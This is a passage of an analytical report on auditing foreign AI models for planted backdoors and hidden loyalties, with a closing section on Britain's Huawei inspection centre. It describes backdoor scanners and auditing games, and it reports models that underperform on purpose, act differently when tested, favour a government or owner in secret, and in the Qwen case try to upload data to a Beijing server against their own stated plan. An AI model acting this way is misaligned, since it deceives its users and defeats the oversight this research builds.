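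Researchers have since tried to discover the trigger itself, not just recognise inputs that contain it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. When the researchers knew the sequence, they could use the model's internal features to separate triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a problem closer to a real inspector's, in which the inspector knows which bad action to fear but not what triggers it. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, and recovered those of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further so that it can state its own trigger. A buyer who holds the weights could try this on a copy.

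### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for inspectors who have a model's weights and nothing else. It takes advantage of a flaw in the backdoors that researchers usually plant, which is that the model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 responses under different settings. A backdoored model often repeats pieces of the planted examples, including the trigger.
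2. It picks out fragments of text that recur in the responses.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the model process the fragment almost separately from the question, and to make its answers more predictable and unlike its usual ones.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on a set of ordinary prompts, and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

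The Microsoft team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile phrase, and the scanner detected 36, or 88 per cent. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-phrase test, and did not need a clean version of the suspect model for comparison.

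These are the best figures from any of the recent experiments, but 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The Microsoft scanner may also catch a smaller share of other people's backdoors. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on their own models, both caught fewer backdoors than their makers had claimed. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of them.

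Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that real triggers are less exact than the ones in the theorems. In the smallest model, one piece of the five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An inspector who can succeed with a fragment has far fewer possibilities to try, although an attacker might be able to make the trigger more exact with extra effort.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the scanner's limits. The scanner does not work on models that customers can reach only through a programming interface, it works best when a trigger always leads to the same response, and it can miss other kinds of backdoor. Its last step also depends on measuring bad behaviour. The team used a measure of repetition for the fixed phrase and a standard vulnerability checker for the code. Nobody has a comparable tool for detecting advice that leans slightly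 towards a foreign government, so the scanner could find the right trigger for a hidden loyalty and fail to recognise it.

### Using a clean model for comparison

Haselhorst and colleagues use a different method, which does need a clean model. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and look for the groups on which the two differ most.

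One test model had a backdoor that responded to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter stood out clearly, and so did prompts from people obsessed with another fictional series. An auditor who had no idea what to look for could have used these prompts to work out the trigger. All eight backdoored models in the test gave a clear signal when the trigger was present. But if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning, so the method gives the auditor little help in finding it.

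The method produces a ranking for a person to interpret, and some group of prompts will top the list even for a model with no planted behaviour. The eight successes therefore do not establish a false-alarm rate. The results also depend on the comparison model. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained models will differ on sensitive prompts anyway, because their developers have taught them to refuse different things. If an American agency used an American model to check a Chinese one, or the reverse, the largest differences might well concern politics, whether or not anyone had planted anything. A state developer that trains a model from scratch also has no obligation to publish a related clean model for comparison.

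### Audits that look for an aim

A broad loyalty may have no fixed trigger for a scanner to find, so auditors also need practice at finding a general aim or bias. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an auditing game that provided such practice. They gave a language model the hidden aim of pleasing the scoring system used in its training, including by exploiting that system's known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the organisers had trained it.

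*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which three of four teams found a model's hidden aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth, which could use the model only through a programming interface, failed. The successful teams searched the data, examined the model's internal features and tried to provoke revealing answers. None of these methods requires a model without the hidden aim for comparison.

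The result fits the common view that deeper access makes audits more reliable, but four teams are a very small sample, and only one of them had limited access. A different team might have succeeded with the interface alone. The game also used only one model, which the organisers had tampered with, so it could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms. A state that buys a rival's model may get the weights but will rarely get the training data, so it would have less access than the successful teams but more than the fourth.

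People can play such a game only once with the same model, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They made 56 models from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, Meta's open-weight model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Four of the models subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, which is the kind of hidden loyalty that worries governments. None of the 56 readily admitted to its behaviour when asked.

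The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each model and each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
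|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a way of altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

Two of the three extra tools in the table made the auditor less successful. The attempt to make models more honest often led them to report faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on those. When given the test summaries, the auditor relied too heavily on the tests' suggestions and asked fewer questions of its own.

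The best tools varied the model's inputs and did not examine its internal activity. This seems to contradict the 2025 game, but the human teams in that game could pursue a clue for days, whereas the agent often failed to understand relevant clues from inside the model. For example, when it audited a model that inserted prepared answers to pass programming tests, it saw features related to competitive programming but went on to ask general questions about puzzles. Stronger agents may make better use of the same evidence. A buyer needs more than an ordinary chat window for some of the methods that vary inputs. The most successful one sends raw text without the usual chat format, which anyone who holds the weights can do but some commercial services do not allow.

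Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent with the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. A real buyer would not know which group a foreign model resembled.

The 58 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often an audit would catch a hidden loyalty to a foreign government. It averages results over behaviours such as flattery, which shows up in almost any conversation, and the auditor had ten guesses and correctly assumed that there was something to find. Because every model in the set had a planted behaviour, the trial also gives no false-alarm rate. None of the tools compared the suspect model with a clean copy, but one relied on a catalogue of internal features that another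 group had prepared for the public Llama model. A buyer could not count on having such a catalogue for a rival's new system.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell an audit from ordinary work can behave well during the audit and act on a hidden loyalty afterwards. The auditors would then get the same clean result whether or not the model had such a loyalty, so the result would not be evidence either way. The 2024 sleeper agents did this crudely, using a cue such as the year in the prompt. A capable model might not need a planted cue, because tests often look artificial. They may describe invented companies or present an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave.

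Ordinary commercial models can already recognise tests to some extent. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* reports that the best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 83 per cent, against 92 per cent for the human comparison group. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, which may score higher. The experiment measured whether models could recognise a test when asked. It did not establish that they would use this knowledge to deceive anyone, but a developer who wanted them to could build on this ability.

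Access to the weights helps with this problem, because a model that gives innocent answers may still process a test differently inside. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. Haselhorst and colleagues, who had the weights, identified such a model very clearly. It did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password, and its internal activity on these questions was far from normal even without the password. This was an easy case, because the auditors could guess that multiple-choice questions were worth including. In another 2025 experiment, Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda took a model that behaved differently in tests and made it act as if it were in real use by altering its internal activity.

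A buyer can also make its tests harder to recognise by taking them from its own files. A foreign ministry, for example, can give a model on an isolated machine real past work, such as cables and draft agreements, and compare the answers with what its own staff produced. Even then, the planted behaviour could depend on a date or an event that has not yet occurred.

### What a clean audit does to suspicion

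The catch rate and the false-alarm rate determine how much an audit should change a buyer's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that a ministry thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and that its auditors wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean models.

Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden loyalty and 900 would not. The auditors would clear 855 of the 900 clean models. If they caught half of the disloyal models, they would also clear the other 50. Of the 905 models that passed, about 5.5 per cent would therefore have a hidden loyalty. In general, if p is the initial probability of a hidden loyalty, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean audit is p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

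| Share of hidden loyalties the audit catches | Chance of a hidden loyalty after a clean audit | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 9% | 25% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

An audit that catches 15 per cent of hidden loyalties is hardly worth paying for, because the ministry will be almost as suspicious as before if it finds nothing. If an audit that catches 95 per cent finds nothing, that nearly settles the question, at least for uses where a small risk is acceptable. The last column shows that even after an alarm from the best of the three audits, there is about one chance in three that the model is clean, so the ministry should confirm the finding by another method before acting on it in public.

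A fairly good audit can become a poor one if disloyal models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose an audit catches half of the disloyal models that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If a disloyal model recognises the audit 70 per cent of the time, the overall catch rate is half of 30 per cent, or 15 per cent, and the chance that a model which passes is disloyal rises from 5.5 to about 9 per cent.

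A second audit is valuable only if it can catch what the first one missed. Two fully independent audits that each catch half of hidden loyalties would lower the suspicion to about 3 per cent. If the second team used the same tools and had the same blind spots, the figure would stay close to 5.5 per cent. A buyer with a limited budget will therefore usually learn more from a different method than from a longer run of the same one.

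A ministry cannot tell from these experiments which row of the table applies to a state-made model. Microsoft's 88 per cent catch rate is for fixed phrases in fairly small models. If AuditBench's 22.2 per cent for its hardest group were the true catch rate, a clean audit would leave a suspicion of 8.3 per cent. A ministry can do the calculation with both a high and a low catch rate, and ask whether it would still use the model if the low one were right.

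### How far the results apply to a state developer

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model further. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and recognisable part of the model's internal activity, whereas a behaviour that arose throughout training could be spread more widely. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that the backdoors they made may be easier to detect than those of a determined adversary, who could check a model against the public scanners before release.

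The models in these experiments were also much smaller than the most capable systems that states buy. Haselhorst and colleagues worked on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the largest model tested with the Microsoft scanner had 14 billion, and AuditBench's main models had 70 billion. The TrojAI teams found that at least one type of detection got worse as models grew.

Planted cases may also be harder to detect than real ones. The AuditBench researchers trained their models to withstand questioning and could repeat the process until it worked. Real conspirators have to hide their work from colleagues and may get only one attempt before the release date. Evading a detector can also make a backdoor less reliable. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide their Harry Potter backdoor from their own detection method, the backdoor stopped working more than half the time. They tested this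 on only one backdoor and call the result preliminary.

Auditors of a foreign model also have to decide whom it might secretly serve. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to one politician. None of their five fixed black-box tests detected the loyalty when the auditor did not know whom it served. When the auditor did know, each test detected it in 0 to 17 per cent of attempts. A ministry inspecting a foreign model can start with some obvious suspects, but it would have more trouble listing the circumstances in which the model would act for them.

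The number of conversations needed to test every combination rises quickly. Testing 20 possible principals in 50 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations. The auditor would also need similar conversations about people whom nobody suspects, because an honest model can seem loyal when a user pushes it hard enough. Lamerton and Roger therefore recommend starting with the most plausible threats. A ministry that follows this advice should record which principals and circumstances it tested, because a clean result is little evidence about those it left out.

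## Tests of foreign AI models already in use

Testers of a real foreign model do not know in advance what they should find, unlike researchers who plant a behaviour in a model for auditors to detect. The testers also often have a commercial or political reason to hope for a bad result. Since 2025, governments and firms have reported political censorship, weak defences against attackers, less secure code for some users and unexplained attempts to contact a developer's servers. None of these reports has established that a developer trained a model to secretly serve a government.

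### What American government evaluators measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate the leading Chinese models and to assess possible security holes and "malign foreign influence". Its more recent evaluations, however, have mostly measured the models' capabilities.

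In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report that NIST had identified the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities to date. Four months earlier, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. One test used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also did not refuse to help with the attacks. Governments have good reason to want these figures, but they do not measure whether a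 model is loyal to Beijing, to its user or to nobody.

In May 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and checked its developer's claim about the model's capability, not its loyalty. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The evaluators committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst, and they included tests that are not public. They also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to make sure they were running the model properly.

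The latest evidence about political influence dates from December 2025, when CAISI published results for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship. The pattern suggests that the developer was complying with China's rules on services for its own public, since a developer trying to influence foreigners would more likely slant answers in the languages they speak.

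The most wide-ranging evaluation was also the earliest. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and reported three results that affect trust:

- Agents, which are models that can take actions through other software, were easier to hijack if they used DeepSeek. Those built on its most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
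- The same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak. The American models answered 8 per cent.
- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of what CAISI judged to be inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did.

The hijacking and jailbreak results are serious, but careless training would be enough to explain these weaknesses, and both criminals and intelligence services could exploit them. The narrative test measured bias in one direction only, so it could not have detected an American model that repeated misleading claims by the US government. A Chinese institute could build the opposite test. The evaluators also worked for a department with a stake in the result. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced the findings by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI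 is "dangerous and shortsighted".

### CrowdStrike's test of politically sensitive prompts

The American security firm CrowdStrike investigated whether political bias also affected non-political work. In September 2025 it announced that DeepSeek wrote worse code for people China disfavours. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, reports nearly twice as many flaws in code for some groups. In November the firm published its method and lower figures in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

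CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and told each model whom it was working for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran each task five times in each of 121 such settings, including one with no added words, which made 30,250 responses per model. Another language model scored the security of the code. A human checked 85 of these scores and found that the scoring model had identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 per cent of them.

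In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when nothing was added to the prompt. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, which is about eight more flawed programs in every hundred. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

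Chance could account for part of this. If each of those two rates comes from 250 responses (50 tasks, five times each), the gap between them is about 2.2 standard errors, which would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But CrowdStrike compared 120 settings with the baseline, and about six would pass a 5 per cent significance threshold even if the added words had no effect. The firm does not mention correcting for this. The stronger evidence is that the groups it names are all ones that Beijing treats as sensitive, a pattern that chance would not produce.

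CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Because the firm ran the downloaded weights itself, no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused the refusals. In some cases the model wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning and then refused to do it.

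CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests the cause may be "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour changes how a model acts elsewhere. Training a model to treat Falun Gong as bad might make it do bad work whenever the name comes up. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when customers worry about AI, so its view that the insecure code was probably not deliberate is more credible.

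CrowdStrike gave the same prompts to two Western open models but published their flaw rates only for prompts with no added words, so a reader can't tell whether those models also wrote worse code for certain groups. The OECD's entry lists the Islamic State among the groups that got flawed code, and Western governments are as hostile to that group as China is. A model from any country might write worse code for an organisation that most of its training text condemns.

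### Booz Allen's trials with a government user

CrowdStrike's triggers mostly concerned China's political disputes. A foreign government cares more about how a model behaves when its input indicates that it is working for that government. In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested this with four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The firm's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes more than 2,800 trials, and its technical appendix gives the number as 3,389. Together, the five models wrote about 460,000 lines of code.

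In the main comparison, the testers asked for the same program, such as a console for managing user accounts, once without naming a customer and once for a US government agency, changing only a few words of the request. They also counted how often the models refused programming tasks that a US agency might set on subjects sensitive in China, such as building a tip line for Chinese whistleblowers.

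| Model | Change in flaw score when the customer was a US government agency | Refusals of tasks sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | no change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest flaw score of all five models, including the American one. A Chinese model can therefore refuse a third of politically sensitive work and still write the most secure code in the test. A model's country of origin alone does not predict the quality of its code or how it responds to an American customer.

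Booz Allen wrote that it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally, and it did not claim to have found backdoors. It also called the results a snapshot from a single experiment. Booz Allen was less careful in its press release, where it said that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code", which suggests intent. It also said that three of the four had produced significantly more vulnerable code for the government user, but those three included DeepSeek, whose figure was 5 per cent. The firm works for the US government, sells AI evaluation and recommends a ban on the Chinese models. The models' four developers did not respond when Fox News asked for comment.

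The 130 per cent figure is open to doubt because the study compared requests that named no customer with requests from a US government agency, which mention both a government and the United States. Qwen might write a different and more error-prone kind of program for any government. The testers included a Chinese central government agency among their 27 settings, but neither the report nor the appendix gives a flaw score for it. If Qwen's code for that agency was just as bad, the cause would be the request for government software rather than the mention of the United States.

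The scores are also based on few programs. Booz Allen reports in its appendix that it scored only 1,016 runs for flaws, or 30 per cent of the total, because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 settings, that is seven or eight programs per combination. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the main comparison may have more, but it published no margins of error. With so few programs, a change of 5 per cent could easily be noise. Refusals also seem too rare to explain so many missing scores, since the five models refused only about 35 per cent of the time on average, even on the sensitive tasks. If a model refuses some kinds of work more than others, the remaining programs may not be comparable between customers.

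The testers also wrote versions of the tasks about Russia to find out whether the refusals were specific to China. For example, they asked for one tool to detect hackers working for the Chinese state and another to detect hackers working for Russian intelligence. This is a good control, but the result Booz Allen reports doesn't fit its own figures. According to the appendix, every Chinese model always refused the China version and accepted the Russia version. The appendix lists 11 prompts about China and 9 about Russia, so each model would have refused 55 per cent of all the prompts, or 100 per cent of those about China. The published rates run from 8 to 80 per cent. The firm's example, a whistleblower tip line, is one of two China prompts with no Russian counterpart.

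The models' written reasoning gave more direct evidence about the causes of refusals and faulty code. DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned China's ban on Falun Gong before the model declined to write code for the group. When the testers asked MiniMax for air-defence software, its reasoning cited a rule against helping with any country's military systems, but it still wrote the program, with more errors than usual. The reasoning suggests a conflict between following a general safety rule and completing the task, though an American official who saw only the faulty program might suspect sabotage.

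### Taiwan's tests and China's notice about Claude Code

Taiwan has more reason than most governments to look for Chinese influence because Beijing claims the island. In 2025, its National Security Bureau tested five Chinese systems: DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao. The bureau concluded that they regularly produced content in line with the Chinese Communist Party's messages, including distorted history, according to Lokmat Times' *Chinese CCP-influenced AI sparks outrage as Taiwan imposes government-wide ban* (2025). Separate tests by Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center led to similar conclusions. The article gives no prompts, scores or comparison models, and because both bodies answer to the same government, their agreement is weaker evidence than an outside tester's agreement would be. Their finding is still easy to believe because testers elsewhere keep getting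 similar results. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI* (October 2026) reported that researchers found Alibaba's Qwen would not discuss Tiananmen Square.

Chinese authorities have also made accusations. In July 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, contained a backdoor that posed a "serious threat", according to Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*. Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer, where it can read and change files, and sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that the China National Vulnerability Database reported "what it described as a backdoor vulnerability", which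 led Alibaba to prohibit internal use. Xiao treats the episode as one more sign of distrust on both sides.

The ministry has the same kind of interest in its finding as the US Commerce Department has in CAISI's. It made the announcement when American officials were publicly criticising Chinese models, and Alibaba competes with Anthropic. The claim could still be true, but officials use "backdoor" for many things, including a deliberate entry point for intruders, software that secretly reports on its users, and an accidental flaw that an intruder could exploit. Before relying on the notice, a third country would want to know which versions it covers, what the software does and under what conditions, and whether independent testers find the same thing.

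Such a claim is easier to check than one about a model's loyalty. The part of Claude Code on the programmer's computer is ordinary software, so testers can record what it sends and examine its code. They could show that it collects data without its maker having disclosed this, but not what the maker meant to do with the data. They would also learn nothing about the dispositions of the Claude model, which stays on Anthropic's machines.

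### Grok's searches and Qwen's upload

Users sometimes notice that a model favours its owner before any official tester does. In July 2025, people using Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, saw in its displayed reasoning that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. He also obtained the standing instructions xAI gave the model, which did not tell it to consult Musk.

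xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and looked for what the company or Musk had said so as to agree with them. The company presented this as a fault and changed the instructions so that Grok would rely on its own analysis. The explanation fits what users saw, but outsiders could not check it against the training records. A foreign ministry that asked Grok for advice would have received Musk's opinions in either case. And the users noticed only because Grok displayed its searches. If it had learned Musk's opinions in training, it would have had nothing to look up.

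In a more recent case, in October 2026, the Canadian AI developer Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of Alibaba's new open-weight models, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then inventoried the machine it was running on and tried to upload a short test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection.

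The Alibaba model's attempt to send data to a Beijing server worried users who run open-weight models themselves to keep their data at home. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. It calculated that a service handling ten million actions a week might still see up to 100 attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. An ordinary trial could easily miss the behaviour. If the rate were exactly one in 100,000, a buyer who monitored 100,000 actions would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no attempts.

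Critics offered an innocent explanation, reported in The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*. Developers train agents on thousands of practice tasks in simulated computers. If Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to its servers, the model would have learned to do the same. Some also objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere typed the start of a network command and let the model complete it, since this steers the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such help, and published its raw records and a script for repeating the test.

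Other firms then reproduced the behaviour. Zenity Labs, a security company, traced a related behaviour, contacting Alibaba servers in Singapore, to the Qwen3.8 family, but found no clear trigger. Another evaluator, Vals AI, found that the Singapore requests often contained invented details. According to Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, every firm that repeated the test thought an accident more likely than a backdoor, but none ruled out a backdoor. Cohere sells its own models to governments and would benefit if they avoided Chinese ones, but it published its records, so readers can check its account.

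### Why the cause is hard to infer

If a test shows only that a model writes worse code for an American agency than for an unnamed customer, a government cannot tell why. The developer may have intended it. Censorship training may have affected the model's other work, as CrowdStrike suspects. The training data may associate the American government with outdated or badly written software. The difference may also come from chance or from errors in scoring the code.

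A government can calculate how much such a finding should raise its suspicion. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a developer has sabotaged a model. If a sabotaged model would show the difference 90 per cent of the time, and one that had not been sabotaged would show it 30 per cent of the time for innocent reasons, the finding raises that chance to about 14 per cent. If better controls cut the 30 per cent to 3 per cent, the finding would raise it to about 61 per cent. Ruling out innocent causes therefore helps the government far more than collecting more examples of bad code.

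Testers also tend to miss loyalties they aren't looking for. American agencies search for loyalty to Beijing, but have much less reason to search for loyalty to their own government. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that an executive branch that tests the domestic models it uses has both the means and the motive to have a loyalty to itself built in. It calls for Congress to set up an evaluator that the executive does not control. A third country that buys from both powers could reduce the problem by running both the American and the Chinese tests on models from each country.

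### A test that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would start from what each explanation predicts, so that the results could count against some of them.

| Explanation | What testers should then see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | More flaws for likely targets than for otherwise identical customers, especially flaws an outsider can exploit | Equally bad code for a Chinese ministry |
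| Side effect of censorship training | More flaws for groups that Beijing censors, even in programs no spy would care about | No effect for Falun Gong or Tibet |
| Skewed training data | Similar effects in models from other countries that learned from similar text | An effect found only in Chinese models |
| Chance or faulty scoring | Effects that vanish with new tasks or a different scorer | The same effect in repeated tests |

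The prompts should differ only in the name of the customer. A request for an American tax office would have counterparts for Chinese, Brazilian and Russian tax offices, all of the same length and with the same security requirements. Booz Allen built one pair nearly this way, with a Chinese and an American telecoms engineer whose descriptions match almost word for word. But its description of an American defence contractor mentions classified systems and strict security standards, while the neutral description has no security guidance. Testers should also include a group that every government condemns, such as the Islamic State, and run all the prompts on models from several countries. Whoever scores the code should not know which customer it was for.

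The language of the prompts matters because training can change a model's behavior in one language and leave it almost unchanged in another, as with Kimi K2 Thinking. Booz Allen ran its tests in English and Mandarin but based its published findings on the English prompts. If censorship training causes the flaws, they should be more common with Mandarin prompts, whereas a saboteur targeting American agencies would make sure the flaws appeared in English.

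Testers should also compare a downloaded copy with the version on the developer's servers. If only the hosted version treats American customers differently, the cause is the developer's instructions, a filter or different weights, and a ministry could avoid the problem by running its own copy. If both versions show the difference, the cause is in the weights. CrowdStrike tested downloaded weights for this reason, and Booz Allen used both kinds of access.

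The testers should publish their prompts, predictions and scoring method before they begin, which is known as preregistration. This would stop them from trying 120 groups and reporting only the three that gave a striking result, and would make them decide in advance how many programs they need. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent, they would need about 400 independent programs for each customer. If they tested 120 customers and corrected for that many comparisons, they would need about 1,000 each. Most of these programs should come from different tasks, because repeating a task adds less information than writing a new one. According to Booz Allen, most companies run each prompt once before they accept a model, which is too few runs to detect an eight-point rise.

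Finally, a team with no stake in the result should repeat the test. The Qwen case is the best example so far, because several firms confirmed the behaviour within weeks and narrowed down the likely cause. A careful saboteur could still defeat the whole design by making the model write bad code for a few Chinese customers too, or by waiting for a sign that only a real target would give. Cohere believes that nobody outside the laboratory that trained Qwen can say whether the upload was deliberate. Alibaba could help settle the matter by letting outsiders search its practice tasks for the Beijing address.

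## How states inspected foreign software and telecom equipment

Governments sought access to foreign vendors' code and records long before they asked about AI models. Britain got more access than most. For over a decade, a laboratory in Oxfordshire took apart equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and for several years its overseers published the findings. Buyers elsewhere read a vendor's code, trusted a neutral country or relied on a published standard, and some were deceived.

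### A Huawei laboratory under British oversight

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in November 2010. The British government had agreed this with the company because its equipment was spreading through Britain's telephone and broadband networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. The Independent reported that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called for an urgent review when it discovered this in 2013, even though the staff had passed security vetting. Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"* quotes the committee's objection to a "self-policing arrangement". The committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to staff the centre.

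After a review by the National Security Adviser, published as *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the UK government left the centre inside Huawei's British subsidiary and set up a board to oversee it. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei's British management, government departments and the network operators. GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed, but they all agreed on the reports of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Huawei's own executives therefore accepted severe criticism of its products, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss as British politics.

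The centre needed engineers who could analyse telecoms software and pass the vetting Britain requires of its intelligence officers. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* states that the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and examined 39 products that year. It reported its findings to the NCSC, the operators and Huawei at the same time. The NCSC made rare exceptions, as in 2019, when it delayed telling Huawei the full details of a serious vulnerability so that the operators could protect themselves first.

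Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering in the centre's work. They looked at budgets, hiring, planning and the delivery of code and equipment, but not at the quality of the technical work. They had no major concerns, though they did find small lapses. In 2019, three reports on low-impact flaws reached Huawei too early, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. The *Annual Report 2021* describes a more serious problem, a contractual matter that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board insisted that no contract should limit that choice.

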